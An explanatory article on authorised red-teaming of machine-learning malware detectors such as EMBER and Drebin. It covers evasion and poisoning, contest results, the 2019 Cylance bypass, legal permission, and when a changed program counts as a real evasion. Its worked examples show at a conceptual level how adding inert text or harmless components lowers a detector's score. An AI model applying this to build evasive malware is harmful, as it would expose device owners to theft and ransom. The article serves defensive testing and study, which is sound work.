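# Ethical hacking and red-teaming of machine-learning malware detectors: how they improve detection, and where they fall short

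## How machine-learning malware detectors work and why they are attacked on purpose

Malware is software designed to harm the people whose devices run it, for example by stealing passwords, locking files for ransom or sending text messages at the victim's expense. Antivirus products have long caught it with signatures, which match files that analysts already know to be malicious. Signatures are little use against malware that nobody has catalogued, so vendors add heuristics (rules of thumb about suspicious traits) and machine learning. A machine-learning malware detector, or detector for short, is a model that computes a score for a file or program and flags it as malware when the score passes a threshold. A training algorithm derives the model's rules from many programs that people have already sorted into malicious and harmless.

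Small changes to a malicious program can lower its score below the detection threshold without stopping the damage it does. Security firms and researchers therefore attack detectors with the owner's permission, hoping to find such changes before criminals do and to retrain or redesign the detector in time. Whether this works depends a good deal on how the detector classifies programs.

### From labelled files to a verdict

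A detector starts from labelled samples. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, note that even a trained analyst can need a long time to label one file, so builders usually use the verdicts of existing antivirus products through VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 of them. In their own collection of Windows files, they counted a file as malicious when more than 40 products flagged it and as harmless when none did. They concede that this makes the set relatively easy to classify. For the successor collection, *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) require only five products with no known business ties to one another to flag a file as malicious, and they wait at least 30 days before the final scan of a file that looks harmless. Both rules depend on antivirus verdicts, so malware that every product still misses would be labelled harmless.

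The builder then turns each program into features, a fixed list of numbers. Static analysis takes them from the file without running it, and they describe which system functions the program calls, how large its parts are and what text it contains. Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually on an isolated test machine, and records what it does. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware, provides both kinds of features. Its dynamic part has 17,483 features per app, covering network activity, file operations, processes, messages between processes and calls to the operating system. Static analysis can catch malware before it runs, though, as Anderson and Roth note, no static method can settle every case. Dynamic analysis can observe code that a program unpacks or downloads only once it is running, but it takes more time and computing power.

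The model receives only the list of features. Two programs with the same features get the same score, even if one wipes the disk and the other plays chess. Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of actual programs the problem space.

The model computes a score from the list of features. The EMBER classifier, which Anderson and Roth published with their data, consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a branching set of questions about the features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Someone then chooses the threshold score for flagging a file, which sets the balance between missed malware and false alarms. At a threshold of 0.871, the EMBER classifier caught about 93% of the malware in its test set and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless files. With up to 1% false alarms allowed, it caught more than 98%. On a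 million harmless files, the looser setting could produce 10,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 at the stricter one, and Joyce and colleagues note that many uses demand a rate below 0.1%. The owner of a detector therefore knowingly accepts some missed malware. An attacker only needs a program that scores below the threshold, such as 0.87 at the stricter setting, even if a typical harmless file scores lower.

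### The detectors that testers attack

For Windows program files, the usual research target is EMBER, the name of a dataset, a feature format and a classifier made of 100 decision trees. The dataset holds features from 1.1 million files. The format represents each file as 2,351 numbers that describe its headers, the functions it imports and exports, the size and randomness of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and the text inside it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes EMBER as a widely used benchmark, and uses a later version of the classifier, trained on the 2018 edition of the dataset. Some models don't use hand-picked features. MalConv, for example, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. When Anderson and Roth trained it on the files behind EMBER, it caught 92.2% of the malware at the 0.1% false-alarm limit. The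 trees caught slightly more and needed far less computing.

On Android the counterpart is the detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) presented in *Drebin*. They wanted it to work on the phone itself, where constant monitoring of running apps costs too much, so Drebin uses static features only. Each feature is a yes/no fact. Does the app request permission to send text messages? Does its code contain a particular web address? Their data yielded about 545,000 such facts, and any one app has only a small fraction of them. Training gives every feature a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points away, and the score is a plain sum:

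score(x) = sum of the weights w(s) over all features s that app x contains

The detector flags an app x as malware when score(x) exceeds the threshold t. Suppose, with invented weights, that permission to send text messages adds 0.9 to the score, a call that reads the phone's identity number adds 0.4, and a common screen component subtracts 0.3. An app with all three features scores 1.0, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 flags it. In experiments by Arp and colleagues, Drebin caught 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

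Researchers still use Drebin despite its age. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call its feature set the de facto standard in the field. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) proposes a privacy-preserving Android detector that builds on it, partly because it still performs well against modern malware.

EMBER and Drebin are research models. A company is more likely to protect its laptops and servers with an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which watches what programs do and may stop a process, cut the machine off from the network or alert an analyst. A static model can be one layer of such a product. According to Joyce and colleagues, the scanners behind VirusTotal also combine several methods: signatures, heuristics and machine learning.

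### Why accuracy on past samples is not enough

Detection rates like 93% or 94% are measured on files that nobody has altered to fool the detector being tested. According to Anderson and Roth, such rates carry over to new files only if those files follow a distribution similar to that of the training data. Adversaries have a strong incentive to create files that don't.

A machine-learning detector is often easy to break because training picks up whatever separates the malicious files from the harmless ones, which may not be harmfulness itself. The Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool with just seven features, is an example. Its harmless training files came largely from Windows, and critics suspected that it had learned to tell Windows components from everything else. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their test set, it raised a false alarm on 53% of the harmless files and missed 8% of the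 malware. They left open whether the skewed sample or the tool's age caused the errors. An attacker can also change traits that merely accompany malicious code without touching the code itself. In the invented Drebin example, adding one more harmless component with a weight of −0.3 lowers the app's score from 1.0 to 0.7, and the detector lets it through.

Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files in circulation that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first but at least five flagged later, and ran their own classifier on these evasive files. Its PR AUC, a measure of how well a detector finds malware without raising false alarms (1 is perfect), was 0.997 on ordinary test files and 0.57 on the evasive ones. That drop exaggerates the difference, because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the evasive one, and PR AUC tends to fall when malware is scarce.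 ROC AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, does not depend on the share of malware. It fell from 0.997 to 0.954, which means the classifier misranked about 3 such pairs in 1,000 in the ordinary test and about 46 in 1,000 in the evasive one. Joyce and colleagues consider ROC AUC too flattering here, but even by this measure the evasive files are much harder to detect.

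Nobody had designed those files to evade that particular classifier. McFadden and colleagues deliberately attacked seven Android detectors with an automated method, which reached a mean success rate of 78.8%. That rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows and is allowed to change, so it doesn't predict how any given product would perform. It does show that a detector can perform well on older malware but still fail often against an attacker who adapts.

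Detectors also become less accurate over time because both malicious and harmless software change after training, a problem researchers call concept drift. McFadden and colleagues observe that malware writers make some of these changes in response to detection, so drift and deliberate evasion partly overlap.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the malware to get past a detector already in use, leaving the detector unchanged. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds manipulated samples to the training data so that the detector learns to make errors. It can, for example, miss one family of malware. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they occur, which separates evasion from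 poisoning.

Evasion and poisoning require different repairs. An owner who discovers an evasion can train the detector on the new sample, but one who discovers poisoning has to work out which of the old training samples to distrust. A test for evasion checks only whether malware can get past the finished model, without changing the training data.

### Attacking with permission

Ethical hacking means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses and report them. The permission and the reporting distinguish it from criminal hacking, though the techniques may be identical. The term covers three more specific practices.

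| Practice | Permission | Goal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | The owner agrees to the test, and the defenders usually know about it | Find ways around the security features of a given system | A list of weaknesses, with evidence |
| Red-teaming | The organisation authorises it, often without warning its defenders | Act as a real adversary would and see how the defence copes | An account of what the attack achieved and which defences worked |
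| Automated adversarial testing | The model's owner runs or allows it, or has released the model for such research | Generate many changed samples and count how many get past | A success rate, and variants for retraining |

Red-teaming and automated testing overlap, and a red team may well use an automated tool, but a red team imitates an adversary. NIST's glossary entry *red team* describes a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary, with the aim of improving security by demonstrating both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. Automated testing can be done without specifying who the adversary is. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest of this kind, held at the 2025 IEEE SaTML conference, which scored Android detectors on feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and drift. Permission is rarely an issue with research models. Anderson and Roth, for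 example, listed research on adversarial attacks among the intended uses of EMBER. Permission is more likely to be an issue when the target is a vendor's live service.

The findings also differ from those of ordinary security testing. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small code change often fixes a conventional software flaw, whereas many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. When a detector misses a variant, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Its owner can change the features or the design, or retrain the model with the variants that evaded it labelled as malware (adversarial training).

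The red team of a malware classifier looks for wrong labels on programs the team already knows are malicious. Red-teaming a chatbot, by contrast, usually means looking for harmful or forbidden answers, and somebody has to judge what counts as harm.

### The argument for the practice

The argument for attacking one's own detector is that finding its gaps before attackers do, and closing them, will make the people it protects safer. This argument rests on seven premises.

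1. The test variants are working malware. Each changed program that gets past the detector still does the harm that the original did.
2. The testers have about the knowledge and access of real attackers. They know roughly as much about the detector, and get roughly as many tries at it, as a criminal would.
3. Retraining closes the gaps found. Once the variants are in the training data, the detector catches them and others made the same way.
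4. The gain extends to untested attacks and later malware. The retrained detector also resists methods that the testers never used, and goes on doing so as software changes.
5. The gain is worth its cost in staff time, computing, false alarms and any loss of accuracy on ordinary malware.
6. A better model makes a better product. An improvement in the classifier carries through to the antivirus or EDR product around it, and so to the machines that the product protects.
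7. The work helps defenders more than criminals. Whatever attackers learn from published methods and tools, defenders gain more from them.

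## Who tests detectors, and how an authorised test is run

Several of these premises depend on how carefully the tester works. A variant that evades the detector is evidence of a new weakness only if it still runs and the detector caught the original malware. Testers therefore work in a fixed order, from a written agreement to a second attack after the repair, and a mistake at any stage can spoil the result.

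### From permission to a list of misses

A red team and its host first agree on rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, these set the scope of the test, the adversary the team will imitate, the acts that are off limits, and the timetable for disclosure and publication. The host also gives reasonable legal protection to testers who stay within the rules. If the scope covers only the classifier, and not the software that opens and reads each file for it, testers may report that the model is robust while criminals exploit the file reader. The scope may also include systems that the host has no right to let testers attack. A company can authorise attacks on its own laptops, but not on the antivirus vendor's servers that receive files from those laptops.

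Next the team prepares isolated machines so that the live malware it works with can't spread. Isolation can distort the results, though. Malware that waits for commands from a remote server may sit idle on an isolated machine, and the tester can't easily tell an idle variant from a broken one. A product that scores files partly in the vendor's cloud may also perform differently offline.

The testers then pick malicious files that the detector already catches. Suppose a detector misses 70 of 1,000 malicious files before anyone alters them. The testers set those 70 aside, because the attack didn't cause those misses, and alter the other 930. If altered versions of 186 of them get through, the attack success rate is 186/930, or 20%.

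This selection can skew a test too. In 2019 the security firm Endgame, which joined Elastic later that year, co-sponsored the first round of what became the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. Entrants altered 50 malicious files to get them past three openly published models. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* explains that the organisers adjusted the thresholds so that the models caught every file in the contest. At those settings the EMBER trees flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000 harmless files, but the two neural networks flagged more than half. That rate is far too high for a real product, and the organisers said that none of the models was fit for production.

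CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, an account from the organisers' side, reports that they chose only files that all three of that year's models detected and that left stable traces in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The contest therefore excluded malware whose traces change from run to run, though criminals can use such malware.

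Testers make the variants by hand or with a program that applies changes from a fixed list, called a capability set. The program can't reveal a weakness to a change that isn't on the list. Automated changes also break many programs. In 2018 the antivirus vendor Trend Micro described a program that tried combinations of 32 predefined changes on malware. Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security* reports that when the program combined changes blindly, about 7% of the variants escaped detection, but only about 3% were undamaged. About one in 500 did both. A tester who didn't check for damage would have counted about 35 evasions for every one that left the file undamaged. Trend Micro's check showed only that a file still ran, not that it still did harm.

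The check that submitted files work as malware can fail. During the last five days of the 2020 contest, a software bug made the system accept every file, including files that crashed. The organisers declared the wrong winner, noticed the mistake only after he had sent in his solution, and then had to reorder the scoreboard.

The outcome of a test depends on what the detector returns after each variant is submitted. When Trend Micro's program could read the detector's score after each try, it found one working evasion per 60 variants instead of one per 500. Trend Micro concluded that security products should hide the score. If testers use a score that criminals can't see, they may overstate how quickly a criminal would succeed. Limits on the number of tries also matter. After the 2020 organisers decided to break ties in favour of whoever had queried the models least, contestants submitted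 their files much more slowly.

Finally, the testers record each submission with its original file, the model version, the threshold and the verdict. They include failed attempts because the success rate can't be calculated from the successes alone.

### A finding is not a rate

A single working malware variant that gets past the detector is a finding, because it shows that a weakness exists. The evasion rate, the share of files or attempts that get through, depends on who tried, how often they tried, and what changes the rules allowed.

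According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC*, contestants made almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade the models, and the best models missed fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 180 each. Yet the leading contestants got between 25 and 32 malicious programs past every model. Clumsy and repeated attempts lower the miss rate, but a criminal can discard a hundred failed variants and use the one that worked.

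A rate is still the right measure for comparing a detector before and after a repair, provided the testers keep the files, the permitted changes and the number of tries the same. One finding may be enough for an owner who only wants to know whether anything needs repair.

### Diagnosis, repair and the second attack

Once the testers have a list of missed variants, they try to work out why each one got through, usually by comparing it with the original to see which features changed the score. They can easily stop too early, after explaining one variant but before finding the general weakness behind it. For weaknesses with no known fix, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general class of weakness separately from each way of exploiting it. In a detector, the class might be that harmless-looking content can outweigh malicious content, and one way of exploiting it might be to add a certain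 block of text. An owner who confuses the two will block that text but leave the weakness in place.

The red team has to demonstrate the weakness and argue fairly for the risk it poses, and the host has to work with the team on a remedy. One remedy is to retrain the detector. Trend Micro also lists finding new features, searching for related malware, and relying on another component of the product to catch the variant. Each can go wrong. For example, if someone mislabels the variants as harmless, retraining will teach the detector to let them through, and new features may cause new false alarms.

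The second attack needs fresh variants as well as the old ones, because a detector may catch the old ones only by having memorised them from its new training data. The testers should also rescan a large set of harmless files, because a detector that flags everything would pass any evasion test. The two neural networks in the 2019 contest flagged more than half of harmless files.

### Four kinds of tester

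The stages are much the same whoever does the work, but testers differ in what they can reach and what they want to know.

| Tester | Usual access | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own team | The full model, its training data and the product around it | Large numbers of variants made by known kinds of change | Changes that nobody has added to its tools |
| Academic team | Published models, seldom a live product | Weaknesses common to several models, with comparable rates | Defences in the rest of the product |
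| Public contest | Models that the organisers accept, under fixed rules | Unexpected combinations of changes, and faults in the test itself | Anything that the rules exclude |
| Uninvited researcher | A copy of the product | A striking weakness in one product | How often the weakness works on other malware |

The idea of an automated internal team goes back at least to Hyrum Anderson's work at Endgame. According to SecurityWeek's *Bot vs Bot in Never-Ending Cycle of Improving Artificial intelligence*, he proposed in 2016 and 2017 that one machine-learning program continually probe a detector, so that its owner could fix its blind spots before criminals found them. Few organisations were ready for it. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity, for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. Of the 25 that gave a usable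 answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only six of the 28 were prepared to assign staff to the problem.

CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, later described its own automated testing in *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023). Its system has a set of generators for each supported file type and can make millions of unique, working variants. Staff add new attacks as CrowdStrike's researchers or outsiders describe them. The company reports that adding such variants to the training data gave a 19% increase in "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels". Presumably, more of the malware still scored as clearly malicious after being altered, but CrowdStrike doesn't define the measure or say whether the 19% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.

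The same post reports that, on data chosen to resemble real-world samples, an experimental detection rate rose from 80% to 90% as the team added more variants to the training data. This halved the share of malware missed at a fixed false positive rate. Both figures come from the vendor, in a post that also advertises the product, and outsiders can't check them without the data.

Academic teams seldom have the access to a detector that its vendor has, so they mostly attack published models. These models make comparison easier. McFadden and colleagues, for example, compared one attack's results on seven Android detectors, which a vendor has little reason to do. Some teams get closer to a product by working with its owner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) developed a defence for Gmail's malware classifier, and Google has since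 deployed the defence.

### What the contests turned up

In a survey after the contests' 2021 round, half the respondents came from information security and 38% from machine learning. Kaspersky, an antivirus vendor, entered the malware track with a team of two data scientists and a security expert.

According to *Adversarial Malware Attack and Defense*, a blog summary of the series, the winners of the first round in 2019 got every file past all three models, helped by a programming bug in one of them. For the next round, Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) also invited defenders to submit models for others to attack. About 60 people registered. Two entries contained a working detector, and five people evaded at least one model with malware that still worked.

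The 2020 winners, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, beat all three models, but they had built one of them. CUJO AI then ran ten of the original files and the winners' altered versions through VirusTotal. The average detection rate fell from 79% to 62%, although some scanners caught an altered file after missing its original. Ten files are too few for a reliable rate, but the drop suggests that changes developed against contest models can carry over to some commercial scanners.

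Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced a phishing track alongside the malware track for the third round. The malware detectors were more realistic than before, because the organisers accepted only models that flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless files in a separate test set. Six models qualified, and the defender whose model allowed the fewest evasions won the prize, under the rule that MRG Effitas, one of the partners, had announced. For the first time, nobody got a perfect score against the malware detectors. Ceschin and Botacin won both the attack and the defence, and the organisers attributed part of the pair's advantage to knowing their own model.

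The organisers also banned one method in 2021 because conventional antivirus software would have caught it. Contestants who attack only the model can win with methods that would fail against a complete product. According to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), the contest switched to phishing detectors and face recognition in 2022, so that round produced no results on malware.

### The Cylance bypass

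In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, found that adding harmless-looking text to malware could get it past the machine-learning model in Cylance's antivirus product, with no change to the malicious code. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes their own success rates of 100% on the top ten malware of May 2019 and close to 90% on a set of 384 samples. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers and vendors handle security flaws, put the reported rate at about 85%, while Cylance measured 50% in internal tests. The centre's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) treats the gap as unimportant because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

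The parties did disagree about how widely the bypass worked. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case as a "universal bypass" and refers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cylance rejected that word. According to Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, the company said that the technique got past one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The method failed on between a tenth and half of the files, so it wasn't universal in the ordinary sense, but it was still a serious weakness in a product on sale.

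Skylight published its findings on 18 July, the day Cylance learned of the problem, and Cylance issued a patch on 21 July. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for skipping the private warning that most researchers give.

Cylance added controls against tampering with features, made the model detect when a few features weighed too heavily, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It called the vulnerability fully remediated. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text from working and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and not from retesting the patched product.

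### Recent vendor practice

Some vendors now invite outsiders to attack their products, as Skylight did without an invitation. Elastic's *Behavior rule bug bounty* offered rewards to outsiders who could get past its behaviour-based alerts on Windows, with an initial period from 28 January to 1 September 2025. These alerts come from detection rules, not a machine-learning model, so the scheme is only a precedent for testing classifiers. Elastic's bounty policy restricts testers to their own accounts, or those whose holders have given explicit permission, and requires them to supply steps that Elastic can reproduce.

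Reproducible evidence matters because outside claims can be wrong too. When a researcher announced a serious flaw in Elastic's EDR product, Elastic replied that his reports lacked evidence of a reproducible exploit and said it was bringing in a neutral third party to review the finding.

CrowdStrike has taken part in public research. One of its data scientists worked with Joyce and colleagues on the EMBER2024 collection, which includes a set of evasive files. In 2026 CrowdStrike also presented a pair of AI models as continuous "red-and-blue teaming", meaning attack and defence at machine speed. Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* notes that the cost and detection figures came from CrowdStrike's own evaluations, as they did in 2023. Uninvited testing is probably getting easier. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, argues that language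 models already help people take defensive products apart and understand how they work.

### Permission and the law

A researcher who scans files with an antivirus product on her own computer isn't breaking into anyone else's machine, so any dispute is more likely to concern the product licence, which may forbid reverse engineering, competitive testing or publication of the results. If she sends thousands of variants to a vendor's cloud service, she is using the vendor's computers, and laws against unauthorised access also become relevant.

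Vendors sometimes enforce such licences. In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a product-testing firm, over a test that CrowdStrike said breached its terms. A federal judge refused to block publication of the results, and the two companies settled in 2019.

In the United States, the main law on unauthorised computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, which the department defines as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical locks on software. The Librarian of Congress has exempted good-faith security research from that ban and renewed the exemption in October 2024, but the exemption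 doesn't override the terms of a licence.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating a defence for good-faith researchers, which the Act did not then contain. His statement gives testers no legal protection, so a tester in the UK should get written permission.

In the European Union, the law varies by country. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computer systems, at least in cases that aren't minor. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires them to set up coordinated channels for reporting flaws, and its non-binding recitals encourage guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in 2025 gave researchers legal protection if they meet conditions such as reporting flaws promptly.

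EU law gives licensed users more freedom to test software. Under the 2009 software directive, a lawful user may observe, study and test how a program works while using it in the ways the licence allows, and a contract term that forbids this is void. The right covers the user's own copy but gives no access to the vendor's servers.

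## When a changed program counts as a successful evasion

A fully authorized test can still give misleading results if the testers count something as an evasion that isn't one. This mistake is easy to make because a detector scores a list of features, and a tester can change that list without building a program that has those features.

### Changing the numbers or changing the program

In a feature-space attack, the tester edits the list of numbers that represents the program until the detector's score falls below the threshold. In a problem-space attack, the tester edits the program itself, extracts its features again and checks the new score. Editing the numbers is quicker, since a tester who knows the model can often calculate which ones to change, but it doesn't produce a program that could infect a phone.

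An image classifier's features are the pixels, so anyone with a new list of pixel values has a new image. A list of software features can't be converted back into a program this way. It may record that an app can send text messages and contains a certain web address, but it doesn't contain the app's code, and some lists match no working program. Researchers call the difficulty of finding a real program that matches a changed list the inverse mapping problem.

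McFadden and colleagues explain that with yes/no features like Drebin's, the difficulty of a change depends on its direction. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker has to add the corresponding code or permission to the app, while turning a 1 into a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs.

Many researchers use an intermediate method, which *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) calls a restricted feature-space attack. The tester changes the numbers, but only in ways that a "remapping function" can turn back into a real object. *CARE* describes this as more common than an end-to-end attack, which outputs a real file. However, the result is only as reliable as the remapping function. Unless someone builds the file and runs it, the researchers are assuming that the malware still works.

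### A worked example

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features, as Drebin does, and flags any app that scores 1 or more. Permission to send text messages weighs +2, and a call that reads the phone's identity number weighs +1.5. Two components common in harmless apps, a settings screen and a calendar view, weigh −1.5 each. A malicious app has the first two features and sends texts at the user's expense.

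| Version of the app | Score | Does the detector flag it? | Can it still send the texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Settings screen added | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Settings screen and calendar view added | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Text permission removed | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Text permission and identity call removed | 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 | No | No |

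Only the version with both harmless components is an evasion. A feature-space attack with no limits would make all four changes at once and reach a score of −3. An app with those features would have a settings screen and a calendar but could not send texts, so it would not count as an evasion.

The table also makes the successful version look easier than it would be in practice. A component usually needs other code in order to fit into an app, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these side-effect features. If x is the original feature list, δ the intended change and η the side effects, then:

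features of the changed program = x + δ + η

If the calendar view needs another permission with a weight of +0.7, the score is 1.2 instead of 0.5, and the detector still flags the app. Testers generally can't calculate η in advance, because the same addition can have different side effects in different apps. They have to build the program and extract its features again. Pierazzi and colleagues automated this work on Android, and it took a few minutes per app on average.

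Feature-space attacks are still useful for ruling out evasions. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits on the numbers. In the example, a tester who may add only one of the harmless components can see, without building anything, that the score won't fall below 2, barring side effects. But a success in feature space guarantees a working variant only if the tester can produce every permitted list exactly and without side effects, which is rarely possible with software.

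A detector that withstands every permitted change to its input numbers has passed a meaningful test, provided that the limits on those changes were no tighter than a criminal would face and the search missed nothing. If the detector fails, the changes that fooled it may all describe programs that can't exist.

### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a problem-space attack, and McFadden and colleagues still use them in 2026. Let z be the original malware, T a series of changes, T(z) the changed program and φ(T(z)) its feature list. The attacker looks for the T that makes φ(T(z)) look as harmless as possible to the detector, subject to these limits:

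- **Available transformations:** T contains only changes from the set that the attacker can make.
- **Preserved behaviour:** z and T(z) give the same result on every test in a chosen set of behaviour tests.
- **Plausibility:** π(T(z)) = 1 for every plausibility test π, where 1 means a pass.
- **Survival of preprocessing:** A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected preprocessing step A, so the step leaves the changed program as it was.

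A feature list might score as harmless because it shows 40 fewer imported functions than the malware has. It fails the condition on available transformations if the testers' tools can only add content to a file, because those tools cannot produce a program with that list. Testers with other tools might be able to, so a success rate means little unless the report lists the permitted changes.

Whether a changed program meets the condition on behaviour depends on the chosen tests. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so testers can only show that the two behaved alike in every test they ran. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack by Yang and colleagues because its changes could substantially alter what an app did, which may explain why so many of the altered apps failed.

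In their own attack, Pierazzi and colleagues added only code that never runs, then installed and started each changed app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They call this a smoke test because it couldn't explore everything an app might do. Their case that the apps stayed malicious therefore rests far more on how they designed the changes than on watching the apps do harm. That's reasonable for code that never runs, but it would be weak support for an attack that rewrote the malware's own code.

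A variant is plausible if it looks like a real program to someone who inspects it. Early versions of the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues tended to add too many permissions, so the researchers capped the number and banned the ones that Android classes as dangerous. A torch app that asks for thirty permissions would fail this condition. It might still do damage, because on most devices nobody inspects a file before the detector scores it. Plausibility matters more where an analyst or an app store reviews programs. Of the four conditions, it depends most on the judgement of whoever writes the tests.

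Preprocessing is any cleanup of a file before the model scores it, such as stripping out redundant code. Rosenberg and colleagues disguised malware with system-function calls that had no effect. Pierazzi and colleagues object that dynamic analysis could identify and remove these calls, which would undo the disguise.

Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they attacked a detector of malicious PDF files. It relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects, which is a poor guide to whether the file is malicious. Pierazzi and colleagues remark that such brittle features are usually the first to change when someone improves a model. A variant that exploits one still exposes a fault, but the detector's owner may be able to fix it with little effort.

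### What each kind of change does to the features

Adding inert content means inserting text or data that the program never uses, as the Cylance bypass did. In EMBER's format, this changes the file's size, the text found in it and how often each byte value occurs, while the imported functions can stay the same. Detectors that read raw bytes, such as MalConv, are directly exposed, and Zhang and colleagues cite several such attacks on them. Drebin ignores most inert content unless it includes something on the feature list, such as a web address. The addition is unlikely to damage the malware, but a preprocessing step may be able to strip out the added content.

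Adding harmless code turns 0s into 1s in a feature list like Drebin's, which lowers the score wherever the new features have negative weights. This doesn't work against monotone detectors, which are designed so that no added feature can lower their score. The original code stays in place, so the malware should behave as before, but an addition can still have visible effects. Pierazzi and colleagues left out one type of component because it could make the phone offer the malicious app whenever the user opened a PDF.

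Reorganising code changes its form but not what the program does, for example by reordering its instructions or renaming its parts. This can remove suspicious features as well as add harmless ones. It can't remove all the suspicious ones, because an app that needs permission to send texts has to declare it to Android, and the detector can read that declaration. Reorganising also changes the malicious code itself, so a mistake is more likely to break it. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided disguising code this way because the disguise itself may make an app look suspicious.

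### Hard cases

A variant that no longer runs is a failed attempt, whatever score the detector gives it, but it can be left out of the count without any intent to hide it. Pierazzi and colleagues report a 100% success rate against both Drebin and Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that spreads weight more evenly across features so that an attacker has to change more of them. That rate excludes apps on which their modification software crashed, because they attributed the crashes to bugs in a research prototype. Excluding the crashes is fair when testing whether the detectors have a weakness, but it overstates how often an attacker with the same software would succeed, so a report should give the rate both with and without them.

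A changed program that gets past a detector doesn't count as a successful evasion if the detector also missed the original. Pierazzi and colleagues had 5,952 malicious apps in their test set. Before any attack, Drebin caught 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM caught 4,108, and they tested attacks on each detector using only the apps it had caught. If they had included the rest, an attack that changed nothing would have had a success rate of about 10% against Drebin and 31% against Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM would have looked three times as easy to evade as Drebin only because it caught less malware to begin with.

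A variant that works on only some systems counts as an evasion only on those systems. If the original runs on two versions of Windows and the variant crashes on the newer one, the variant has succeeded only on the older version. The weakness is still real, because a criminal may be content with victims who haven't upgraded, but the tester's report should say where the variant worked and count the results for each version separately. Similarly, an app that starts on an emulator will probably start on a phone, but the tester hasn't shown that it does.

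**The malware label comes from two antivirus engines.** Pierazzi and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four of VirusTotal's engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They discarded everything in between, which would exclude a sample with two detections. The two engines may have been wrong, or may have flagged the app for intrusive adverts. If the app is harmless, the detector was wrong about the original, and the lower score after the change is correct. Such a sample can count if there is better evidence that it is malware, such as an analyst's record of it stealing passwords.

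Engine counts also don't show whether a variant is still malicious. If 30 engines flagged the original and two flag the variant, the tester may have evaded 28 engines or broken the malware.

### What a test report needs to show

Premise 1 of the argument for red-teaming is that the test variants are working malware. Even a high feature-space success rate can't support this premise, because it doesn't show that a program with the altered features exists. A report on a problem-space test should name the harmful act the testers checked for, such as sending a text to a premium-rate number, and show that both the original and the variant performed it on a named system. Showing only that the variant starts without crashing is weaker evidence. The report should also list the permitted changes and any preprocessing the variants had to withstand.

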